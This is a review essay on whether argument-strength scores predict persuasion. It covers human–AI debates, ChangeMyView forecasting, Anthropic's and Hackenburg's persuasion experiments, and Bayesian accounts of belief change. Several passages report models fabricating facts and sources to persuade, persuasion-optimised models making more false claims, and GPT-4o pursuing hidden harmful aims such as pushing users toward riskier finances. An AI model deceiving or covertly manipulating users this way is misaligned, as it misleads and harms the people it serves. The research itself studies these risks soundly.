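Krippendorff's alpha between the two rankings was 0.410, which is moderate agreement. The rankings order 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters differently. Nearly all the agreement comes from models tending to outrank students in both rankings. Among the students alone, the rank correlation is 0.04, and among the models alone it is −0.37. With so few debaters, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but they give no sign that formal wins could predict which of these models raters would prefer.

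### Does winning show strength or stubbornness?

A player can lose this game only by conceding or retracting, so one who never does either will always win or draw, even by ignoring good objections. A player who honestly accepts a good objection loses. Each model also decides for itself whether it has conceded, with no independent judge. The researchers acknowledge that some models may be more deferential than others and that a neutral adjudicator might have produced a different ranking.

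The instructions for the multi-agent set-ups also discouraged giving way. The step that chose the sentences came with a list of moves ranked by persuasiveness, with conceding and retracting at the bottom. Yet these set-ups did not consistently rank higher than the basic ones. GPT-4o fell from 4th in its basic form to 11th as a multi-agent system and 13th with retrieval, while Grok 3 rose from 12th to 3rd and then fell to 14th. The game may therefore reward something besides refusing to concede, and a player who keeps asking "why?" does put pressure on a weak position.

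A formal win depends on how an opponent responded rather than on how well the premises support the conclusion, so it is closer to a measure of whether one person was persuaded than to the strength scores discussed so far. But the students were arguing for assigned sides, so they could concede a claim without believing it any more than before.

The formal ranking is also the less reliable of the two. By the study's counts, the 13 students filled only 60 places in the debates, fewer than five each on average, compared with 36 for each model set-up. The top-ranked student may have come first based on only a few debates. Mistral Medium's basic set-up came second without debating a human. The study has no significance tests, so part of the gap between the rankings could be chance. Another part could come from the raters seeing only four turns at a time, whereas the formal result depends on how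 the whole debate ended.

Individual raters often disagreed about the excerpts (alpha was 0.188), but every pair of debaters received 42 judgements, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters produced very similar rankings. The models' lead in judged persuasiveness is therefore fairly secure for this topic and these opponents. But the opponents were undergraduates with no stated debating experience, and some said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might reason better, concede more readily, or both.

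### Swaying listeners and analysing arguments

Persuading an audience and understanding the structure of an argument may be separate abilities. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a version of ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo. They converted the transcripts to audio, using two similar voices, and played them to 15 listeners. The five who didn't know that any speaker was an AI reported changing their position 62% of the time. The five who knew that at least one speaker was an AI, and the five who knew exactly which, reported changing theirs about 34% to 35% of the time.

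These percentages include both listeners whom the model persuaded and listeners whom its opponent persuaded, without distinguishing them. They may also overstate the effect. Listeners in the two informed groups said about a third of the time that their position had changed, but their ratings of agreement with each topic did not change from before the debate to after it.

De Wynter and Yuan also had five professional annotators answer questions about each argument in the transcripts, such as whether it gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely. The annotators agreed closely, with an average weighted kappa of 0.86. Four language models then answered the same questions. Their agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and the best average was about 0.3. All four models most often answered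 that an argument gave no reasons, whereas the annotators typically found some.

The paper concludes that a model can argue persuasively without understanding the debate. That may be right, but the models that answered the questions (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1) had not taken part in the debates, so no single model both swayed listeners and failed the test. The result bears more directly on structural scores, because researchers usually use language models to build the networks. If a model often misses the reasons in an argument, the network will lack supporting arguments that the text contains, and no rule for revising the scores can add them.

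### Following strength through online discussions

*Have You Been Convinced?* builds such networks automatically and compares the results with "deltas" from the ChangeMyView forum, which people who post an opinion can award to replies that changed their view. The researchers took 500 discussions of health, migration, climate and European integration, half of which contained a delta. Language models divided the text into short units and labeled which units attacked or supported others. After the researchers dropped discussions with too little argument, 384 remained, of which 202 had a delta.

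The system then gave every unit a starting score. The researchers tried four kinds:

- *uniform*: every unit starts at 1
- *relevance*: a model trained on human ratings scores how relevant the unit is to the poster's main claim
- *centrality*: units in well-connected positions in the network score higher
- *hybrid*: relevance plus centrality, with centrality counting for more near the main claim

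A rule repeatedly passed strength along the links until the scores stabilized. Attacks counted three times as much as supports because supports were much more common. If the main claim's final strength differed from its starting score by at least 0.3, the system classified the poster as persuaded.

The table compares the two best versions with several alternatives. F1 combines the share of "persuaded" verdicts that were right with the share of persuaded posters that the method found. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a discussion with a delta higher than a discussion without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

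| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, uniform starting scores | 55.2% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Network, vote of all four starting scores | 49.7% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Logistic regression on four simple features | 53.9% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reading the discussion | 49.1% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Random guessing | 50.3% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Always answering "persuaded" | 52.6% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

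The best results the study reports, an F1 of 0.57 and an AUC of 0.56, come from two different versions. The logistic regression, which uses only simple features of the network such as the number of attacks, has a higher AUC than either, and always answering "persuaded" gives a much higher F1. Uniform starting scores gave the best accuracy, but it was less than three percentage points above that of always answering "persuaded". The confidence interval for their AUC runs from 0.503 to 0.618. There is probably a signal, but it is very weak. The language models did badly on F1 because they seldom answered "persuaded", and showing them the network barely helped.

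Relevance scores, the starting scores that came closest to measuring each unit's quality, had an AUC of 0.47, which was worse than giving every unit the same score. This is evidence against the idea that stronger arguments persuade more, but the test was unfair because of how the system classifies someone as persuaded. With the study's settings, a main claim that starts at 1 and has no net support or attack settles at about 0.62. The system counts this fall of 0.38 as persuasion, even though the two sides are exactly balanced. With the other starting scores, the main claim can also rise by 0.3, and the formula counts that as persuasion too. Either feature could hide a real connection between argument strength and changes of mind.

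The researchers found two further problems when they examined the failures. Supports were so numerous that they outweighed the attacks, even though each attack counted three times as much, and attacks at the end of a long chain of replies lost their strength before they reached the main claim. A simpler problem may be that one good reply can change a poster's mind, however many other people agree with the original opinion, and a score that adds up the whole network won't reflect this.

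## Do strength scores predict measured changes of belief?

A forum user who awards a delta reports that a reply changed their view, but not by how much. A stricter test of a strength score compares two arguments for the same claim. Researchers show the arguments to separate, similar groups of people, measure how much each group's belief changes, and check whether the argument with the higher score changed belief more. If it does in enough pairs, a developer can use the score to choose between drafts. The test depends on how well researchers measure belief change, which they do in two main ways.

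### Before-and-after answers and control groups

In a *before-and-after* design, people say how far they accept a claim, read an argument, and answer again. Suppose 200 residents give an average probability of 0.50 that injuries will fall, read the cycle-lane leaflet, and then give 0.58. The leaflet may not have caused the whole rise. Some residents will guess that the researcher wants a higher answer and give one. Others will stay close to their first answer to look consistent, which hides some real change. A few will have answered carelessly the first time. Someone who meant 0.4 but clicked 0.1 will probably give a higher answer next time, whatever they read, so people who seemed to disagree strongly at the start will seem easier to persuade than they are.

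In a *control-group* design, researchers choose at random who reads the argument, then compare the groups afterwards. If the leaflet's readers average 0.58 and people who read a recipe average 0.55, the leaflet's effect is 0.03, because careless first answers and the day's news affect both groups alike. This design measures only the average effect, so a leaflet that raised half its readers' answers by 0.1 and lowered the other half's by 0.1 would have a measured effect of zero. Dropouts can also distort the result. If the leaflet irritates some residents into closing the survey early, it will look more persuasive than it was, because the average will include only the readers who stayed. Random assignment also doesn't remove the wish to please the researcher, since only the leaflet's readers can guess which way the researcher might want their answers to move.

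Many researchers combine the two designs by measuring everyone's beliefs beforehand and comparing the groups afterwards. The first answers account for much of the variation between people, so a smaller sample can detect the same effect.

Both designs rely on self-reports, though a campaign may care more about behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of different kinds of message was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

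### Anthropic's experiment

In Anthropic's test of its Claude models, published in April 2024, participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it of about 250 words. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. For each of the 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote the other arguments, each using four different prompts. The study had 3,832 participants, and three of them read each argument.

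Within each size class, newer models changed ratings more than older ones. Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive model, did not differ significantly from the human writers, who had no special training in persuasion. The prompt that produced the most persuasive arguments, out of four, allowed the models to make up facts and sources.

As a control, some participants read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly changed, so people were not simply changing their answers to please the researchers. But most people are certain about the freezing point of water and would probably give the same answer in any survey, so the control can't measure how much an opinion about space ethics would change if someone answered the question twice without reading an argument.

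Anthropic also tried using models in place of the participants. The models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with the human results, though the company gives no figure for the correlation. Anthropic suggests the models may have favoured their own writing, agreed too readily with whatever they read, or lacked the social understanding the task requires.

Another possible reason is that three readers are too few to show how persuasive an argument is. Suppose individual readers' changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, while the arguments' true average effects have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The average of three readers then has an error variance of 1/3, compared with a true variance of 0.04. Even a score that matched every argument's true effect exactly would have an expected correlation with the measured averages of only

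√(0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.333)) = 0.33

With 100 readers per argument, the figure would be 0.89. These standard deviations are invented, but any argument-by-argument comparison has this problem, so a low correlation may reflect the measurements as much as the score.

### Predicting the changes from the text

Because Anthropic released its data, other researchers could test scores on it without recruiting participants. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine each argument for six strategies: justification, simplification, distraction, attacks on reputation, calls to act, and manipulative wording. For each strategy, the model wrote a short analysis and then gave a persuasiveness score from 1 to 10. A small neural network used the scores to predict the rating a reader gave after reading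 the argument.

On 591 records not used to train the network, its root mean squared error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.82 points on the seven-point scale. Labruna and colleagues compare this with 1.44 points for the better of two prompts that asked a model for the final rating directly. The 1.44 is an average over two models, the smaller Gemma-3-12B (1.89) and OpenAI's o3 (0.99), so the network's error was only 0.17 points lower than o3's.

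A more serious problem is that the network also received the reader's initial rating. Most of Anthropic's participants either gave the same rating twice or went up by one point, so anyone who knows the first rating can predict the second quite well. If 60% of readers didn't move, 30% moved by one point and 10% moved by two, someone who always predicted "no change" would have an error of 0.84 without reading any argument. Labruna and colleagues compared the network only with the two prompts, not with a rule like this. Their reported R² of 0.81 is the share of variation in final ratings that the network explains, and much of that variation existed before anyone read an argument. The result therefore doesn't show that the strategy scores predict belief change.

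They also tried to predict how much people gave to charity after an online conversation with a persuader. The network's R² was −0.19, which means its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average donation for everybody.

Their test on ChangeMyView comes closer to the strict test, because it compares two replies to the same post, one of which earned a delta. Across 807 pairs, the reply with the higher average strategy score had the delta 61% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the neural network on other pairs raised the best result to 64.5%. But when a model read the post and scored each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10, with no mention of strategies, the higher-scoring reply had the delta 59% to 62% of the time. Most of the strategy scores' predictive power evidently came from a general impression of the reply.

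All five models also gave the winning replies higher average scores for every individual strategy, including distraction and manipulative wording, although the difference never exceeded about half a point. It seems likelier that the models gave higher scores across all strategies to replies they judged convincing than that distraction wins people over on a forum devoted to careful debate.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the change in belief itself. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, they gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, either harmful (such as getting the person to take bigger financial risks) or benign. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

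Shen and colleagues first applied existing prompts that detect manipulation or rate persuasion, which gave nine scores for each conversation. Eight of the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137. Most of these prompts were built to recognise tactics, and the researchers stress that the prompts may do this well. A conversation can contain many manipulative tactics without changing the user's belief, because the user may see through them.

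Four language models then received the transcript and the person's starting belief, and predicted the person's final belief. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than for any of the detectors. Adding the person's age, personality scores and other details appreciably improved only one model's predictions.

The models were much worse at predicting how large each change would be. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would give a root mean squared error of about 22. The four models' errors were between 20 and 22. GPT-4o's mean absolute error was 14.3 points, and the other three models' were 15.6 to 16.6. Participants' beliefs moved by just under 16 points on average, in either direction, so always predicting "no change" would have done about as well as those three.

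Part of the correlation may also come from people's starting beliefs rather than from what the chatbot wrote. Someone who starts near 100 has little room to rise, so a model can partly predict the direction of change without the conversation. Researchers would need to compare predictions made with the conversation to predictions made from the starting belief alone to find out what the text contributes.

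### Choosing the better of two messages

People's ratings of persuasiveness also need to be checked against measured changes of belief. A meta-analysis found a correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes, after correction for measurement error. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (O'Keefe, 2019) argues that this doesn't support the ratings, because such correlations compare people rather than messages, the same problem that Carrella and colleagues describe. An invented example shows how misleading these correlations can be. Three people read leaflet A and three others read leaflet B. Each person rates their leaflet from 1 to 7, and researchers measure how many percentage points that person's belief moves.

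| | Ratings | Average rating | Belief changes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 5, 10, 15 | 10 |
| Leaflet B | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 |

Across the six people, ratings and belief changes have a correlation of 0.66. Yet a campaign that chose the leaflet with the higher average rating would pick B, which changes beliefs half as much as the other leaflet. A campaign needs a hit rate, the share of pairs in which the higher-rated message also persuades more. The ChangeMyView results are a hit rate of this kind, but the scores come from language models and the measure of persuasion is a single reader's delta.

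Defenders of ratings argue that judging a message effective makes a reader more likely to be persuaded by it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* supports this with two surveys, of 202 and 204 people, about messages that appeal to fear. The researchers compared how well different causal diagrams fitted the correlations, and diagrams in which judged effectiveness leads to persuasion fitted better than the reverse. But the surveys collected all their answers at one time, and the analysis still compares individuals, so it doesn't answer O'Keefe's objection. The randomised anti-vaping trial that Carrella and colleagues cite is better evidence.

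### What moved people in the large experiments

Large randomised experiments can show directly which kinds of text persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, in which 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

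The models used one of eight prompts. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

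Prompts that led a model to make more factual claims also tended to make it more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76. This estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, because each comparison included only eight prompts. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party.

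Training a model to persuade had a larger effect, and one training method also served as a test of a text-based score. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts from a conversation's text how far the person's belief will change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. With openly available Llama models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, an increase of nearly a third. With models that companies had already trained extensively, it added only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8, possibly because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

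This is the clearest evidence so far that a score computed from text can pick out more persuasive text. Random assignment determined who received the selected replies, so differences between readers can't explain the gain. But the reward model was trained on thousands of measured belief changes to predict persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show that an argument-strength score would have chosen the same replies.

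A second set of experiments tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had recent models and several groups of people argue for the same ten British policies in text chats. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so that everyone had a conversation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control, and how many points further the AI moved it.

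| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats.

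Between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out before giving a final answer, and in two of the experiments the dropout rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore recalculated the AI's lead using unfavourable assumptions about the people who dropped out, and the lead remained above zero.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so it doesn't prove that making fewer claims weakened the effect. But when the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely related to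 persuasion than the number of words.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This relationship looks much stronger than the weak predictions Shen and colleagues found, mainly because it compares averages over hundreds of conversations, where most of the differences in how individuals respond cancel out. A developer could use the result to choose between two systems, but it is little help in predicting how one reader will respond to one leaflet.

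Participants also rated how strong their partner's arguments were. They rated the restricted AI's arguments 11.8 points lower, out of 100, than the unrestricted AI's, and the restricted AI also changed beliefs less. The two measures may not be independent, because participants rated the arguments after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds had a reason to call the arguments strong. In a later experiment about donations to Save the Children, people rated the AI above professional canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

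In that experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with the canvassers. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. They didn't use the fact-heavy political prompt because their earlier work had found it less effective at getting people to take political action. That work also found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour can be unrelated, so the reassuring conclusion from the 317 studies may not hold for conversations with AI.

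Whether scores predict changes of belief also depends on when researchers measure those changes. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A score could therefore predict people's answers very well on the day of the experiment but not their views at the next election.

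### When facts persuade and when false claims do

Fact-dense arguments succeed because people respond to claims that appear to support a conclusion, so a strength score that counts such support has some chance of ranking texts correctly. No score based on premises and evidence could predict much if people mostly responded to flattery or to stories chosen for their personality. The network rule DF-QuAD even captures the effect of quantity roughly correctly, since it can give ten mediocre supporting arguments more weight than one excellent argument.

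But counting claims requires no theory of argument. A strength score that also assesses how relevant and reliable the claims are is worth the extra work only if it predicts persuasion better than a count does. The results on accuracy suggest that it might do worse. In the 2026 experiments, the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75% of the variation between groups, compared with 89% for all claims. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. People also barely noticed when claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

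In the 2025 experiments, several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence prompt, fact-checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Another language model did most of the fact-checking, and its ratings were checked against those of professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

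The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts making false claims.

A defender of the Bayesian account can say that the participants were reasoning properly. Someone who can't check a claim has to rely on how far they trust its source, so a false statistic from a trusted source has the same likelihood ratio for them as a true one. On this view, the argument was strong given what the participants knew, even though it was weak given what a fact-checker knows. A developer would therefore need two scores, one using the probabilities readers would give the premises, to predict persuasion, and one using the checked facts, to judge whether the argument is good. The scores will differ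 most for texts full of plausible errors. A reader who discovered the errors would also have reason to trust the remaining claims less, so removing only the false claims could still overstate the argument's strength.

Scoring conversations is a separate difficulty. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chats with 200-word messages written by the same models. GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.1 points and its conversations by about 9, compared with 6.9 and 10.5 for GPT-4.5. Conversations may have been more persuasive partly because they lasted nine minutes on average, which left room for more claims, and partly because the model could answer each person's objections. A network of attacks and supports could represent those answers, but only once someone has the transcript, which is too late to help a developer choose an opening message.

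## Why the same argument moves readers with different prior beliefs differently

Suppose the cycle-lane leaflet contains evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that the evidence is four times as probable if injuries will fall as if they won't. Every reader who accepts that figure should multiply their odds that injuries will fall by 4. The resulting rise in percentage points depends on the reader's prior belief.

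| Prior belief | Odds before | Odds after | Posterior belief | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 21 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 30 points |
| 0.9 | 9 | 36 | 0.97 | 7 points |

When an argument has a likelihood ratio of 4, a reader who initially gives the claim a probability of one-third gains the most, rising to two-thirds. With a ratio of 9, a reader who starts at one-quarter gains the most, rising to three-quarters. Good evidence therefore adds more percentage points among moderate sceptics than among people who are nearly certain either way.

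Two audiences with the same average prior belief can shift by different amounts. If everyone in one town starts at 0.5, the leaflet raises the average by 30 points. If half of another town starts at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the average is also 0.5, but the leaflet raises it by only 14 points.

This can mislead someone who ranks language models by average belief change. Suppose one model's leaflet has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises average belief by 14 points in the divided town. Another model's leaflet has a likelihood ratio of 2 but raises average belief by 17 points among readers who all start at 0.5. The ranking puts the weaker leaflet first because the two groups of readers had different prior beliefs.

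Testing both leaflets on the same audience would prevent this mistake. If readers agree on the two likelihood ratios, the leaflet with the higher ratio will raise every reader's belief further. But published results usually come from different participants and topics. For example, Anthropic's models might well have moved people less on abortion or gun control than on the less familiar topics the company chose, even with equally good arguments.

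### Belief in the claim, the premises and the background

The table covers only a reader's prior belief in the claim, but prior belief in the premises also matters. In the earlier example, news that the council had found the money made Ana more confident that the town would build the lane, which raised her belief that there would be fewer injuries from 0.5 to 0.74.

Ben, another resident, also gives 0.5 to fewer injuries. He thinks less of cycle lanes than Ana does, and gives injuries a 0.55 probability of falling with a lane and 0.05 without one. But he saw the news about the money last week and already gives the lane a probability of 0.9. He learns nothing new from the leaflet, so he stays at 0.5. A survey limited to injuries, taken before they read the leaflet, would not distinguish him from Ana, whose probability rises by 24 points.

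Background beliefs can even reverse an argument's effect, because they determine what the evidence means. Suppose a new leaflet says that the lane will double the number of cyclists. Clara and Dev both expected cycling to stay at its present level, and both gave 0.5 to fewer injuries. Both believe the leaflet. They also agree that, if cycling doubles, injuries have a 0.9 probability of falling if drivers respond by taking more care, and a 0.1 probability if they don't. They disagree only about the drivers. Clara gives 0.75 to drivers taking more care, and Dev gives 0.25. Their new beliefs are:

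- Clara: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70
- Dev: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30

Clara and Dev both accept the same sentence, but it has raised Clara's belief by 20 points and lowered Dev's by 20. In a study with equal numbers of people like Clara and people like Dev, the average change would be zero. No single strength score can be right for both of them, because a score that counts the sentence in favour of the claim has the wrong direction for Dev. An analyst could add the missing premise about drivers, but would then have to choose between Clara's probability for it and Dev's.

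*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a formal model of a community whose members all follow Bayes' theorem. They agree about how their beliefs depend on one another and how reliable the shared evidence is, and differ only in their prior beliefs. More evidence can still push them further apart on the claim they care about. This doesn't contradict a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which states conditions under which people who see the same evidence must eventually agree about future events. That theorem assumes an infinite sequence of evidence, while a leaflet contains only a finite amount.

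Their real-life example is the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans in a national poll were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days later, 22% were unsure, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh. By then 73% of Democrats believed her and 74% of Republicans believed him. The figures fit the theory, but they could have other explanations. The totals could have changed this way without anyone switching sides, and some undecided people may have followed their party or the news coverage without weighing the testimony.

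### When a weak argument backfires

Readers also have beliefs about who is writing and why. If the only argument in a campaign's leaflet is that the lane will have bright new paint, a reader may infer that the campaign had no better one. The *weak evidence effect* occurs when an argument that mildly favours a claim lowers belief in it, as with the faint praise in the reference letter.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied this effect with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides that they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The judge knows which decision each contestant wants.

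Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick, and every length is equally likely. At face value, this mildly favours "longer", because the other four sticks should average 5 inches, which puts the expected average of all five at 5.2. But if this contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are at most 6 inches long and should average about 3.5. That brings the expected average of all five down to 4, so the six-inch stick is now evidence for "shorter".

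The experiment used 723 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. They first saw an example set of sticks and said which ones each contestant would choose to show. Then they acted as judges and moved a slider after seeing a contestant's stick. Two-thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw the weakest favourable stick, their average answer was 34.7, where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The remaining third, who had expected contestants to hold back, averaged 50.1, so the same stick did not change their beliefs on average.

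Barnett and colleagues explain the difference with a model of how a judge reasons about a contestant. In the model, the probability that a contestant shows a stick is proportional to the belief it would produce if taken at face value, raised to the power β. If β is 0, contestants choose at random. The higher β is, the more they favour their strongest evidence. For example, if one stick would produce a belief of 0.8 and another 0.4, a β of 1 makes the contestant twice as likely to show the first. The value that best fitted people's answers was 2.26, which makes the contestant nearly five times as likely to show the first stick. When Barnett and colleagues set β to 100 in a simulation, even an eight-inch stick lowered belief in "longer".

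A rival explanation is that people set a minimum standard for evidence and count anything below it against the claim, whoever presents it. Barnett and colleagues' model fitted better, but only by about 3 points on a measure where each model's score had a standard error of about 9. Stronger evidence for their model is the link between people's expectations and their judgments, which the rival explanation doesn't predict. But the researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as effort. Attention checks and participants' written explanations make this less likely but don't rule it out.

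The effect matters for strength scores because a stick's face value is the same for everyone, and for most participants it predicted the wrong direction of belief change. DF-QuAD has the same limitation, since an extra supporting argument can never lower a claim's strength. A text's effect may also depend on what readers are told about its purpose. Readers who know that a campaign told a chatbot to persuade them have reason to expect its strongest case, while readers who think it is answering a question neutrally do not. The size of the effect in ordinary prose is hard to guess from the stick game, because everyone in the game knew that the best possible stick was 9 inches long, but few residents know what the best possible argument for a cycle lane would be.

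### Concession and refutation on ChangeMyView

Freeborn and colleagues looked for signs that background beliefs influence real arguments. They analysed 3,051 ChangeMyView posts with more than 290,000 comments. A language model listed the persuasive strategies in the replies, and the researchers sorted these into ten categories, such as conceding a point or changing the subject. The language model then labelled each reply with the categories it contained. Another model read each discussion up to a randomly chosen turn and estimated the probability that the poster would later award a delta. The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how these forecasts and the labels were jointly related to the chance of a delta.

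| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

A positive coefficient means that the strategy was associated with more deltas. The sizes of the coefficients are harder to interpret, because in this version of the regression a strategy's effect depends on the forecast. The four remaining strategies, including emotional appeals, had no significant relationship with deltas.

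Freeborn and colleagues suggest that attacking an argument directly draws attention to the background beliefs on which two people differ, so the evidence pushes them apart. Conceding a point or showing empathy first may bring those beliefs closer together. In the cycling example, someone who wants to persuade Dev should talk about drivers before mentioning that cycling will double. If Dev came to share Clara's view of drivers, learning that cycling will double would raise his belief instead of lowering it.

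The study can't test this appealing explanation because nobody measured the posters' background beliefs. People may also concede points mainly to posters who already partly agree with them or have begun to change their minds. Concessions would then correlate with deltas even if conceding persuaded nobody.

The negative result for logic and evidence would trouble a defender of strength scores most, but it is the least secure of the significant results. With ten strategies in the regression, a p-value of 0.029 could easily be due to chance. Some replies may also have received the label for mentioning evidence without using it well. The large randomised experiments, which are a much better guide to cause and effect than forum replies, found that telling a language model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive.

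The forecasts did poorly on their own, and even after the researchers adjusted them with a small amount of data, they were slightly less accurate than a reference forecast based on how often deltas occur. Half a discussion evidently gave the Llama models little information about whether the poster would change their mind.

### Votes and ratings

In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) could compare readers' beliefs with the text directly because users of debate.org often state their politics and religion on their profiles. On the site, two users debate a claim and other users vote by awarding points for conduct, spelling, sources and convincing arguments, with convincing arguments counting most. Voters also state their own position before and after the debate, which separately measures whether they changed their minds.

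Durmus and Cardie trained programs to predict individual votes. They used debates between a conservative and a liberal to predict points, and included only voters who were conservative or liberal themselves. They used debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as a Christian and an atheist, to predict changes of position. Each voter in these debates shared one debater's outlook and had changed position, and the program had to predict which debater had convinced them. The table gives the accuracy of the best predictions from each kind of information.

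| Prediction | Always choosing the commoner side | Match between voter and debaters | Language of the debate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More points, politics debates | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% |
| More points, all topics | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| Changed position, religion debates | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Changed position, all topics | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% |

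Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. The gap is very large for the points voters award, but for changes in voters' positions it is at most two percentage points, and in religion debates there is none. Prior beliefs therefore seem to affect judged persuasiveness much more than they affect belief change, although the comparison is imperfect because one task matched voters by politics and the other by religion.

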